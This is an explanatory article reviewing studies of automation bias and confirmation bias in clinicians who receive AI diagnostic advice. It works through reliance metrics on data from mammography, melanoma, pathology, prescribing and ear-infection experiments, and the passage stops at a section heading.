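# Automation bias and confirmation bias in clinicians using AI advice: what has been measured and how simulations can be calibrated to it

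## What are automation bias and confirmation bias in clinicians who use AI advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, so that the user repeats the system's errors. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to advice or evidence that agrees with what one already believes. Both affect clinicians who use AI advice, which here means any algorithm output they see before the final decision, whether a label, a score, a probability or a written recommendation.

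Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale, BI-RADS, where category 2 means a benign finding and category 4 a suspicious one that calls for a biopsy. Suppose a radiologist sees a cluster of calcium deposits, finds it suspicious and makes an initial judgement of 4. The radiologist then sees the AI advice, which is category 2, looks again, decides that the deposits are probably harmless, and files a 2 as the final decision. If the deposits are a sign of cancer, the patient goes home without a biopsy even though the radiologist's initial judgement was right. Researchers call it a negative consultation when a clinician changes a correct initial judgement to a wrong final decision after wrong advice.

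Suppose instead the radiologist's first reading was also 2, which is wrong. The screen shows the same score, so nothing prompts a second look, and the radiologist files the 2, perhaps with more confidence than before. This is a false confirmation, a wrong initial judgement that the clinician keeps or strengthens because wrong advice agrees with it. The advice and the harm to the patient are the same in both versions.

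The radiologist is invented, but the set-up follows a real experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong, and radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate on those.

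### Automation bias

Mosier and colleagues formally defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, reproduces this definition. The bias can lead to a commission error, in which the user acts on wrong advice, as the radiologist did in giving up the 4. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the user misses something because the system did not flag it.

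An eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review gives an example of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The researchers chose a test set with many AI errors, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary clinics.

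Commission and omission errors are hard to tell apart when a system gives an output for every image. A system that rates a cancer "category 2" has given wrong advice and also failed to flag the cancer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automated advice sways clinicians most when the output is "normal", so these cases deserve attention. It seems clearest to count them as commission errors, because the clinician accepted an explicit answer, and to reserve "omission" for systems that mark only what they find.

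The idea of automation bias came from aviation and from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Autopilots had failed to eliminate crashes, partly because crews grew complacent. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". Researchers have also studied complacency separately. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), places it in situations where several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and tries to combine it with automation bias in a single model. Alberdi (2009) thought complacency too simple an explanation, because an operator's reliance on the computer depends on the particular case, the operator's skill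 and the design of the tool. Alberdi also lists computer-induced "confirmation bias" among the labels then used for the effect, so older papers may use that term to mean automation bias.

Following wrong advice is not always a sign of bias, though. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a hypothetical junior doctor treating a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. After taking the history, examining the patient, and reading the ECG and blood tests, she consults an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% probability to condition A, 13% to condition B, and the remaining 11% to eight rarer conditions. A fits the symptoms, so she treats for A. But the patient has E, one of the rarer conditions, which makes the treatment for A very risky.

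The outcome alone cannot show whether she had automation bias. She did her own work-up first, and her decision was reasonable. Even if the system's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a 76% diagnosis is wrong about one time in four, and a doctor who uses the system sensibly will repeat those errors. It would be automation bias if she stopped checking because the system had answered. For the same reason, a count of wrong decisions after wrong advice cannot by itself show how many were due to automation bias.

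### Confirmation bias

The idea of confirmation bias comes from research on how people test hypotheses. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind the sequence by proposing other triples. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and tried only triples that fitted it. They were told each time that the triple obeyed the rule, so they announced their guess, which was wrong. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying a triple that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would have exposed the mistake.

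A doctor with a first diagnosis in mind can show confirmation bias by ordering tests that would support that diagnosis or by explaining away a result that does not fit. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 13% of psychiatrists searched for confirming evidence, which made a wrong diagnosis more likely. The paper also notes that asking colleagues is generally a good remedy for bias, but a colleague who endorses a mistaken diagnosis can leave the doctor surer of it. AI advice can lead to false confirmation in the same way.

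### When the advice disagrees, and when it agrees

When the advice contradicts the clinician's judgement, automation bias favours switching to the machine's answer and confirmation bias favours keeping the original one. A clinician who keeps the original answer may therefore have neither bias, or both in about equal measure. When the advice agrees with the clinician, both biases favour keeping the answer, feeling more confident in it and looking no further. If the clinician and the machine are both wrong, there is then no disagreement to prompt a second look.

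One data set covers all these situations. In a skin-cancer experiment, 109 physicians judged whether lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from an AI system that explained its answers. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors...*, sorted the 1,508 pairs of decisions by whether the physician's first answer and the AI's advice were correct, and by what the physician then decided.

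| Initial judgement | AI advice | Physician kept the diagnosis | Physician changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 795 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 199 |
| Right | Wrong | 82 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 131 | 19 |

Physicians who had first made the right diagnosis switched to the AI's wrong one in 64 of 146 cases (44%). Those who had first made the wrong diagnosis switched to the AI's right one in 199 of 359 cases (55%). So the physicians could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly. In another 150 cases, the physician and the AI were both wrong and therefore agreed, since there were only two options. The physician kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of them.

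The 131 false confirmations do not by themselves measure confirmation bias. Agreement from a fairly accurate adviser is a good reason to keep an answer, and some of these physicians would have repeated their mistake without any advice. Likewise, the 64 negative consultations do not by themselves measure automation bias. Physicians also dropped 58 correct diagnoses that the AI shared, probably at least partly because of ordinary inconsistency between two readings weeks apart, and some of the 64 must be due to inconsistency too. Showing that either bias caused these outcomes requires a comparison with what the same clinicians do without the advice.

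### Anchoring and automation neglect

Anchoring is easy to confuse with these biases. It is the pull of a previously seen number or answer on a later estimate, whether or not the person adopts it outright. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people before asking them for an estimate. The estimates shifted towards the number that came up, even though nobody trusted the wheel. Automation bias differs mainly in that it works through reliance on a system that seems competent.

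In practice the two biases overlap. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 55%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats this pull towards the AI's estimate as a facet of automation bias, particularly when the advice is wrong and the user fails to move away from it. But the pathologist's initial estimate can also act as an anchor, keeping the final estimate from moving further towards the AI's. Which anchor matters more may depend on whether the interface shows the AI's estimate before or after the clinician has committed to one.

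Automation neglect is the opposite failure: the clinician gives AI advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Research on advice from other people suggests that this should be common. Rosbach and Ammeling's group cite the finding that people on average move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice, when moving halfway would generally be rational for independent, well-meant advice. (If the adviser is the more accurate of the two, halfway is too little.)

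Clinicians who neglect AI advice and clinicians with confirmation bias both keep their original judgment when the advice contradicts it. When the advice agrees with them, clinicians with confirmation bias should become much more confident, while those who discount all AI output should gain little confidence. An experiment can't distinguish the two if it only presents advice that contradicts the clinician.

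### Why both kinds of mistake cost patients

When decision-support tools were clearly weaker than doctors, the obvious danger was that doctors would trust them too much. AI systems now often beat doctors on test cases, so ignoring their advice is also a danger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in October alongside a paper in *Science*, compares physicians with MAI-DxO, a system that chooses what to ask the patient, decides which tests to order and revises its diagnosis as results come in. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the cases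 were simulated and the physicians worked individually, without specialist teams.

If the system and the physicians faced equally hard cases, then the system was right where a typical physician was wrong in at least 47% of the very hard ones (83 minus 36). The reverse was true in at most 17%. A doctor who always overruled the system would therefore miss far more diagnoses than one who always accepted its advice. But the doctor who always accepted it would still be wrong in about one case in six, including some that they would have solved alone.

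Real clinicians fall between these extremes and usually perform worse than the AI does alone. In the skin-cancer data, physicians were right in 66% of unaided decisions and 73% of decisions with advice, while the AI's accuracy was 80%. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written patient cases with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Automation neglect or clumsy prompting could explain why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but the trial tested neither explanation.

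Over-reliance can also harm patients. In a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An interface that simply pushes doctors to accept more advice, or less, reduces one of these harms but increases the other.

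### Simulated clinicians

Finding a better trade-off means testing many designs, and trials with doctors are poorly suited to this because they are small, slow and expensive. The eye-tracking study had ten readers, the mammography experiment had 27, and a trial of deliberately wrong language-model advice had 44 physicians with six written cases each. Trials are slow and expensive because clinicians' time is scarce and a design that compares people with themselves needs a gap of weeks between readings. A team that wants to compare three ways of displaying the advice, at two points in the work, with four error rates, has 24 versions to test. The developer may have replaced the model before the team has recruited enough doctors to test a few of them.

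This explains the interest in simulated clinicians, which are programs that make decisions in place of a doctor. Such a program may follow fixed rules (for instance, accept any suggestion with a displayed probability above 80%), use a statistical model fitted to real doctors' decisions, or be a language model instructed to act as a physician. Developers give it cases and AI advice, record its decisions, and repeat the test with every version of the interface as often as they like. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a "simulated panel of clinical experts" in MAI-DxO, but that panel makes the diagnosis, while a simulated clinician stands in for the doctor who receives the AI's advice.

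The saving is real only if the program makes the same kinds of mistakes as doctors. A simulated clinician that accepts every suggestion will exaggerate both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice. One that ignores suggestions will make the same decisions under all 24 versions, and the team will conclude that the interface design makes no difference.

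## How are the two biases turned into numbers?

A simulated clinician's mistakes can be compared with doctors' mistakes only if both are counted in the same way. Researchers have not agreed on one way, but nearly all their measures start from whether the initial judgement, the AI advice and the final decision were each right.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded all three for 736 decisions. They tested CORA, a system in which a language model (Llama-4 Scout) answers medical questions and cites guideline and textbook passages. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each took 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each cited passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The physicians' accuracy rose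 from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The table below sorts the 736 decisions by whether the initial judgement, the advice and the final decision were each right (R) or wrong (W). Each of the eight possible combinations has a three-letter code, with the letters in that order.

| Code | Initial judgement | AI advice | Final decision | What happened | Decisions |
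| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRR | Right | Right | Right | Right answer kept | 467 |
| RRW | Right | Right | Wrong | Right answer dropped despite right advice | 6 |
| RWR | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice resisted | 31 |
| RWW | Right | Wrong | Wrong | **Negative consultation** | 17 |
| WRR | Wrong | Right | Right | **Useful correction** | 110 |
| WRW | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correction missed | 61 |
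| WWR | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Physician recovered unaided | 0 |
| WWW | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | **False confirmation**, if the advice matched the first answer | 44 |

The condition in the last row matters because a physician and CORA can give different wrong answers when a question has four or five options, so 44 is an upper limit on false confirmations. The melanoma experiment did not have this problem because it had only two options.

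Negative consultations made up 17 of the 128 errors that remained at the end. Missed corrections were far more common, at 61.

Researchers name these combinations differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, 20 of them with novices. Ten of the 22 used a scheme in which any wrong final decision after wrong advice counts as "over-reliance", whatever the person thought beforehand. By that standard, Chanda's physicians over-relied in 61 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, or 66%. But in 44 of those 61, they were wrong before they saw the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without an unaided answer, researchers can't separate reliance on the AI from an outcome that would have happened anyway.

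### Three rates from the same 17 decisions

A "negative consultation rate" can mean at least three things, depending on the denominator:

- Out of all decisions: RWW / N = 17 / 736 = 2.3%
- Out of initially right decisions: RWW / (RRR + RRW + RWR + RWW) = 17 / 521 = 3.3%
- Out of right answers exposed to wrong advice: RWW / (RWR + RWW) = 17 / 48 = 35%

The 2.3% is the figure for estimating how much damage a system does across a day's work. It depends on how physicians behave, how often the AI is wrong, and how often physicians are right when the AI is wrong. The 3.3% is the risk to a physician who already has the right answer and consults CORA. Only the 35% isolates what physicians do when wrong advice contradicts a right answer.

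If an update halved CORA's errors and physicians behaved exactly as before, they would receive wrong advice on about 24 cases they had first answered correctly, and would switch to a wrong answer in eight or nine of them. The rate of such switches would fall to about 1.2% of all decisions but stay at 35% of the cases where a correct first answer was followed by wrong advice. An experimenter who plants extra errors raises the overall rate, again without any change in behaviour.

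This makes published figures hard to compare. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, reported 38 negative consultations among 560 AI-aided estimates of tumour-cell percentage, a rate of 7%. That is three times the 2.3% for CORA, but both rates are shares of all decisions and the two AI systems erred at different rates, so the difference does not show that pathologists are three times as easily misled.

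Estimates on a scale also need a rule for what counts as wrong. In the pathology study, an estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. If the true value is 30%, a pathologist who moves from 28% to 24% after wrong advice has made a negative consultation, but one who moves from 80% to 40% when the true value is 80% has not, even though the error is much larger. The rule makes clinical sense for that test, but it discards most of the information in the pathologists' estimates.

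### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that have since become common. Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use the first, and nine use the second. Both measures exclude decisions where the physician and the AI were either both right or both wrong at the start.

Relative AI reliance = WRR / (WRR + WRW) = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

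Relative self-reliance = RWR / (RWR + RWW) = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Relative self-reliance is 100% minus the negative consultation rate among those at risk. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, someone who ignores it all scores the reverse, and someone who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin scores about 50% on both. Neither number therefore means much without the other. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing people's skill at working with AI, similarly concludes that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

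The physicians in Chanda's study switched in 64% of the cases where CORA could correct them and in 35% of those where it could mislead them. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and better than the physicians in the melanoma experiment, who switched in 55% and 44% of such cases respectively.

The physicians would still have done better by accepting all of CORA's advice. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, against 82.6% for the physicians with its help. They kept 31 right answers by resisting its advice but missed 61 corrections. They also dropped six right answers that CORA agreed with, which accounts for the rest of the gap. A physician who always knew whether to believe CORA or their own answer would have reached 94%.

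*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's decisions with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker and separates two sources of loss: following advice too often or too rarely, and failing to tell good advice from bad. If people follow advice too rarely, showing them the system's track record might help, but if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, they need better information about each case.

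This doesn't make "always accept" a sensible rule for a clinic. The calculation treats every error as equally harmful, and the researchers drew their questions only from the 45.5% of the question bank for which CORA's own check found that it had retrieved enough material.

### The odds-ratio measures

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different family of measures, based on odds. The odds of an error are the number of errors divided by the number of correct decisions.

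Technological impact compares the odds of error without and with AI:

Technological impact = (unaided errors / unaided right answers) ÷ (aided errors / aided right answers) = (215 / 521) ÷ (128 / 608) = 1.96

A value above 1 means that people made fewer errors with the AI. The value reflects the net change in accuracy, so it is the same for a system that corrects 110 errors and causes 23 as for one that corrects 87 and causes none.

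The other two measures compare a harmful combination with its beneficial counterpart:

Automation bias = [RWW / (N − RWW)] ÷ [RWR / (N − RWR)] = (17 / 719) ÷ (31 / 705) = 0.54

Detrimental algorithmic aversion = [WRW / (N − WRW)] ÷ [WRR / (N − WRR)] = (61 / 675) ÷ (110 / 626) = 0.51

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, use the same formulas but call technological impact "AI decision impact" and detrimental algorithmic aversion "self-anchoring bias". They prefer the automation-bias ratio to relative self-reliance, partly because the ratio uses the whole sample, N, and they expect this to reduce uncertainty.

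That advantage looks illusory. In the CORA data, N barely affects the result, since dividing 17 by 31 directly gives 0.55 instead of 0.54. Adding a thousand easy questions that physician and AI both get right would make N much larger but add no information about how physicians respond to wrong advice. That information comes only from the 48 decisions at risk, whichever formula one uses.

The ratio is also easy to misread, and the percentage of right answers lost seems much easier to interpret. The ratio equals 1 when relative self-reliance is 50%, and it grows without limit as self-reliance approaches 0. Campagner's group write that it equals 1 when self-reliance is 0, which contradicts their own formula. They also treat a value near or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias, but people who abandon 45% of their right answers when wrong advice contradicts them would score only about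 0.8. In the four medical studies the group reanalysed, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, which corresponds to losing roughly 2% to 23% of the right answers at risk. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, report a ratio of 1.2 for doctors and students diagnosing ear infections, who lost 174 right answers and kept 148, a loss of 54%.

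### When the judgement is a number

For estimates on a scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice. With I for the initial estimate, A for the advice and F for the final estimate:

Weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The pathologist who started at 40%, saw an AI estimate of 70% and settled on 55% moved 15 of the 30 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person didn't move, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they overshot it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the measure can only record whether the person switched.

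The formula can give extreme values when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the pathologist's initial estimate is 40%, the AI's is 42% and the final estimate is 46%, the weight is 3. If the AI's estimate is also 40%, the formula divides by zero. Researchers often change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, can hide how large the effect is.

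The pathology papers use a variant that always lies between 0 and 1 (the vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction):

Variant = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The variant gives the same answer as the original when the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. Outside that range it can be misleading. If the pathologist reacts to the 70% by dropping from 40% to 25%, the original weight is −0.5, which shows a move away from the advice. The variant is 15 / (45 + 15), or 0.25, the same as for someone who moved a quarter of the way towards it. If the pathologist and the AI both estimate 40% and the pathologist then changes to 50%, the variant is 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the pathologist half-accepted the advice.

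The variant is also undefined when all three numbers are identical, and Rosbach's group left those cases out. That is reasonable for studying anchoring, but it excludes cases in which an expert saw an exact match and kept the number, which is the plainest form of false confirmation when the number is wrong.

A regression avoids the division. Rearranging the original formula gives F = (1 − w) × I + w × A, where w is the weight of advice. Researchers can then fit

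F = b₀ + b₁ × I + b₂ × A + an adjustment for each participant + random error

to all the estimates at once, with b₂ as the pull of the advice and b₁ as the pull of the person's own estimate. Cases of exact agreement can stay in. But if expert and AI tend to give similar numbers, perhaps because both respond to the same features of the image, the regression has trouble telling which of them the final estimate followed.

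### Measuring false confirmation

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the automation-bias ratio all depend on cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the two agree. The obvious measure of false confirmation is WWW / (WWW + WWR), the share of cases with a wrong first answer and wrong advice in which the final answer is also wrong. It was 131 of 150 in the melanoma experiment and 44 of 44 with CORA, but both figures probably include physicians who would have repeated their mistake without any advice.

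Researchers can learn more from these cases by asking clinicians how confident they are before and after the advice. Campagner and colleagues count a doubly wrong case as a good outcome if the clinician's confidence fell, even though the answer stayed the same. Rising confidence in a wrong answer would be the harmful counterpart, and it can occur even when the decision does not change.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues fitted the regression above twice, once to cases where the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the pathologist's own and once to cases where it was further away. If people favour advice that agrees with them, b₂ should be larger for the close cases. To focus on false confirmation, they kept only cases where the initial and final estimates both missed the truth by more than five points. For close advice, they also required the pathologist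 and the AI to err in the same direction.

The comparison measures confirmation bias more directly than a count of doubly wrong cases does. But the researchers selected cases partly by their outcome, so the analysis excludes any pathologist who started out wrong, saw similar wrong advice and corrected the mistake anyway. The two influences are also hardest to separate by regression in the close cases.

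### Compared with what?

Any claim that wrong advice did harm implies a comparison. Researchers use three, and on the same data they can give very different numbers.

Comparing a clinician's answers before and after AI advice shows which decisions changed and in which direction. On the questions where CORA was wrong, physicians were right 52.2% of the time on their own (48 of 92) and 33.7% of the time after seeing its answer (31 of 92), a fall of 18.5 percentage points.

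Comparing wrong advice with right advice gives a much larger number. The physicians scored 89.6% with right advice and 33.7% with wrong advice, a gap of 55.9 points. But the questions CORA got wrong were also harder for the physicians, who scored 21.3 points lower on them before seeing any advice. Another 16.1 points of the gap come from the benefit of right advice, and only the remaining 18.5 from the harm of wrong advice. The mammography experiment in Sánchez's review makes the same kind of comparison. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. That difference shows how much their accuracy depended on the AI being right, but not how much worse they did than with no AI.

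The most direct way to measure the effect of advice is to compare clinicians who receive it with a separate group who don't, ideally assigned at random. This design can also capture omission errors and cases where early advice stops a clinician from forming a judgement at all. However, it gives only the net effect. If 70% are right without advice and 60% are right with wrong advice, 10% may have lost a right answer, or 15% may have lost one while 5% gained one. Reports often express the result as a ratio. A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite in *Stuck on Suggestions* found that faulty decision support made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. If 20% of decisions would have been wrong anyway, about 25% are wrong with the faulty support, which is one extra error in every twenty decisions.

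Comparing people with themselves also picks up ordinary inconsistency. In the melanoma experiment, physicians dropped 6.8% of the right answers that the AI shared (58 of 853). With CORA the rate was only 1.3% (6 of 473), probably because physicians had just answered and merely had to keep or revise. In the ear-infection study, which showed the same images again in a new order straight after the first round, it was 284 of 3,132, or 9.1%. (That one may be too high: the counts imply a final accuracy of 70%, while Hedman and colleagues report 75%.)

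Random wavering therefore probably explains almost none of the 35% loss with CORA, but perhaps 7 points or more of the 44% loss in the melanoma experiment. Its share there could exceed 7 points because people presumably waver more on hard cases, where the AI's errors also tend to fall. Some of the loss with CORA could still come from physicians reconsidering their answers. Chanda's group had no condition in which physicians reconsidered without CORA, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of reconsideration from that of the system.

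Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also change how they treat it, since they then have a position to defend. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this procedure. Clinicians who see the AI's output from the start may behave differently.

### What the average hides

On average, physicians resisted wrong advice about two times in three (a relative self-reliance of 64.6%). When Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, hardly any physicians were close to this average.

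| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice adopted after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Wrong advice resisted after a right first answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Of the 17 negative consultations, 15 happened when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. A simulated clinician set to resist wrong advice 65% of the time would match the overall figure but be far off in both columns.

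It was reasonable for physicians to rely on the citations, which were a useful signal of whether CORA was right. Among questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority saw a supporting citation and 65.8% when they did not. Relying on this signal misled physicians in the cases where it failed, and if anything they gave too much weight to the absence of a supporting citation. In 75 decisions, no citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at the start. CORA was right in 50 of these, but the physicians adopted only 17 of those 50 answers.

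The cells for wrong advice hold only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for resistance is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. The intervals are far apart, so a difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

It is less clear whether the citations *caused* the difference, because the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer and just before making their final decision. They were told to judge support separately from whether they thought the answer was right, but a physician already inclined to switch may have read the passages more generously. Their first answers also seem to have affected the ratings. Physicians saw support for right advice about 85% of the time when their first answer was right and 71% of the time when it was not (calculated from the published percentages). Confirmation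 bias could explain this gap, and so could the fact that physicians who know a topic are better at recognising relevant evidence. To find out, Chanda's group propose pairing right and wrong answers with citations that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and with no citations at all.

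## How often does wrong advice mislead clinicians reading images and test results?

Published estimates range from about 6% to about 80%. The 6% is a share of all cases in which clinicians consulted a computer, including those where the advice was right. The 80% is the share of mammograms with wrong AI advice that inexperienced radiologists rated wrongly. Much of the gap therefore comes from calculating the percentages over different sets of cases, but clinicians also behave quite differently from one experiment to the next.

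### Before modern AI

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt gathered the early evidence in a 2012 systematic review. They proposed measuring automation bias by negative consultations, in which clinicians abandon a correct decision for wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that the review found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. The lower figure matches an experiment described in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, in which clinicians using a diagnostic program made this switch in 6% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the clinician was initially right and the program was wrong.

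*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real treatment in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation that a computer made from electrocardiograms. Because that is a share of the computer's errors, the share of all electrocardiograms misdiagnosed would be smaller. For example, if a computer misread one electrocardiogram in twenty and clinicians accepted a quarter of those errors, just over 1% of all electrocardiograms would end up with a wrong diagnosis.

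Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) ran a more controlled test in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines contained one dangerous mistake, such as a drug that interacts badly with another. The system gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the mistake for another three, and missed the mistake but flagged a safe medicine for the last three. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always check them against a drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert.

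The students missed the dangerous mistake in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with wrong ones. They also withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios where the system falsely flagged it, compared with 7.4% without alerts. So the system's failure to flag a danger added about 29 percentage points to the rate of omission errors, and a false alarm added about 57 points to the rate of commission errors. But the two failures always occurred together, and a student who had just dealt with the false alarm may have felt they had finished checking. The 29 points may therefore overstate the effect of a missing alert alone.

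If a missed danger and a withheld medicine count equally, correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per hundred scenarios and wrong alerts caused about 86. By this rough estimate, the system would do more good than harm if it failed for fewer than about one in three patients, assuming the students' behaviour stayed the same.

### Mammograms with planted errors

The 80% figure comes from the 2023 mammography experiment, in which the researchers invented the AI's suggestions and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, groups the results by the radiologists' experience.

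| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists got two or three right on average, and very experienced ones got five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would send more healthy women for further tests.

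Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. A rating also counted as correct only if it was in exactly the right category. Neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step (4 and 5 both call for a biopsy), so some of the errors would have made no difference to the patient. Sánchez concludes that this kind of evidence does not establish how much harm relying on AI causes or how long it lasts.

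The ear-infection study shows how much a missing baseline can matter. Hedman and colleagues showed 21 photographs of eardrums, for 30 seconds each, to 259 people in Sweden: 33 general practitioners, 148 doctors training in general practice, and 78 medical students. In the second round, they added invented AI probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs. Participants were right 83% of the time when the advice was right and 25% when it was wrong. This 58-point gap is almost the same as the 60-point gap for the inexperienced radiologists.

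But the participants had also diagnosed these photographs without advice, and they were right only 41% of the time on the three where the AI was later wrong, against 67% on the others. So 26 of the 58 points came from the three photographs being harder. Right advice helped enough to add another 16 points, and the harm from wrong advice accounted for only the last 16. The 60 points in the mammography experiment must also include some benefit from right suggestions.

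An experiment on diagnosing autism did include unaided decisions, but too few to support firm conclusions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to each read four children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, participants had a tool that underlines sentences matching the diagnostic criteria and suggests a diagnosis. Participants made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the tool was right (20 of 32), 40.0% when it was wrong (4 of 10) and 66.7% without it (28 of 42).

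The drop from 62.5% to 40.0% may reflect automation bias, but the lower figure is 4 out of 10 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 74%. Clinicians also did no better with right advice than with no advice, which is odd if they were relying on the tool. All ten decisions with wrong advice concerned two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating the diagnosis in one child's record. Clinicians were right about that child in two of six decisions with the tool's wrong advice and in three of six without it. The confidence ratings may be more useful. On a scale from 0 to 2, clinicians' average confidence was 1.40 when the tool was wrong and 1.31 when it was right, which suggests they could not tell when it was misleading them.

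### Pathologists with and without a countdown

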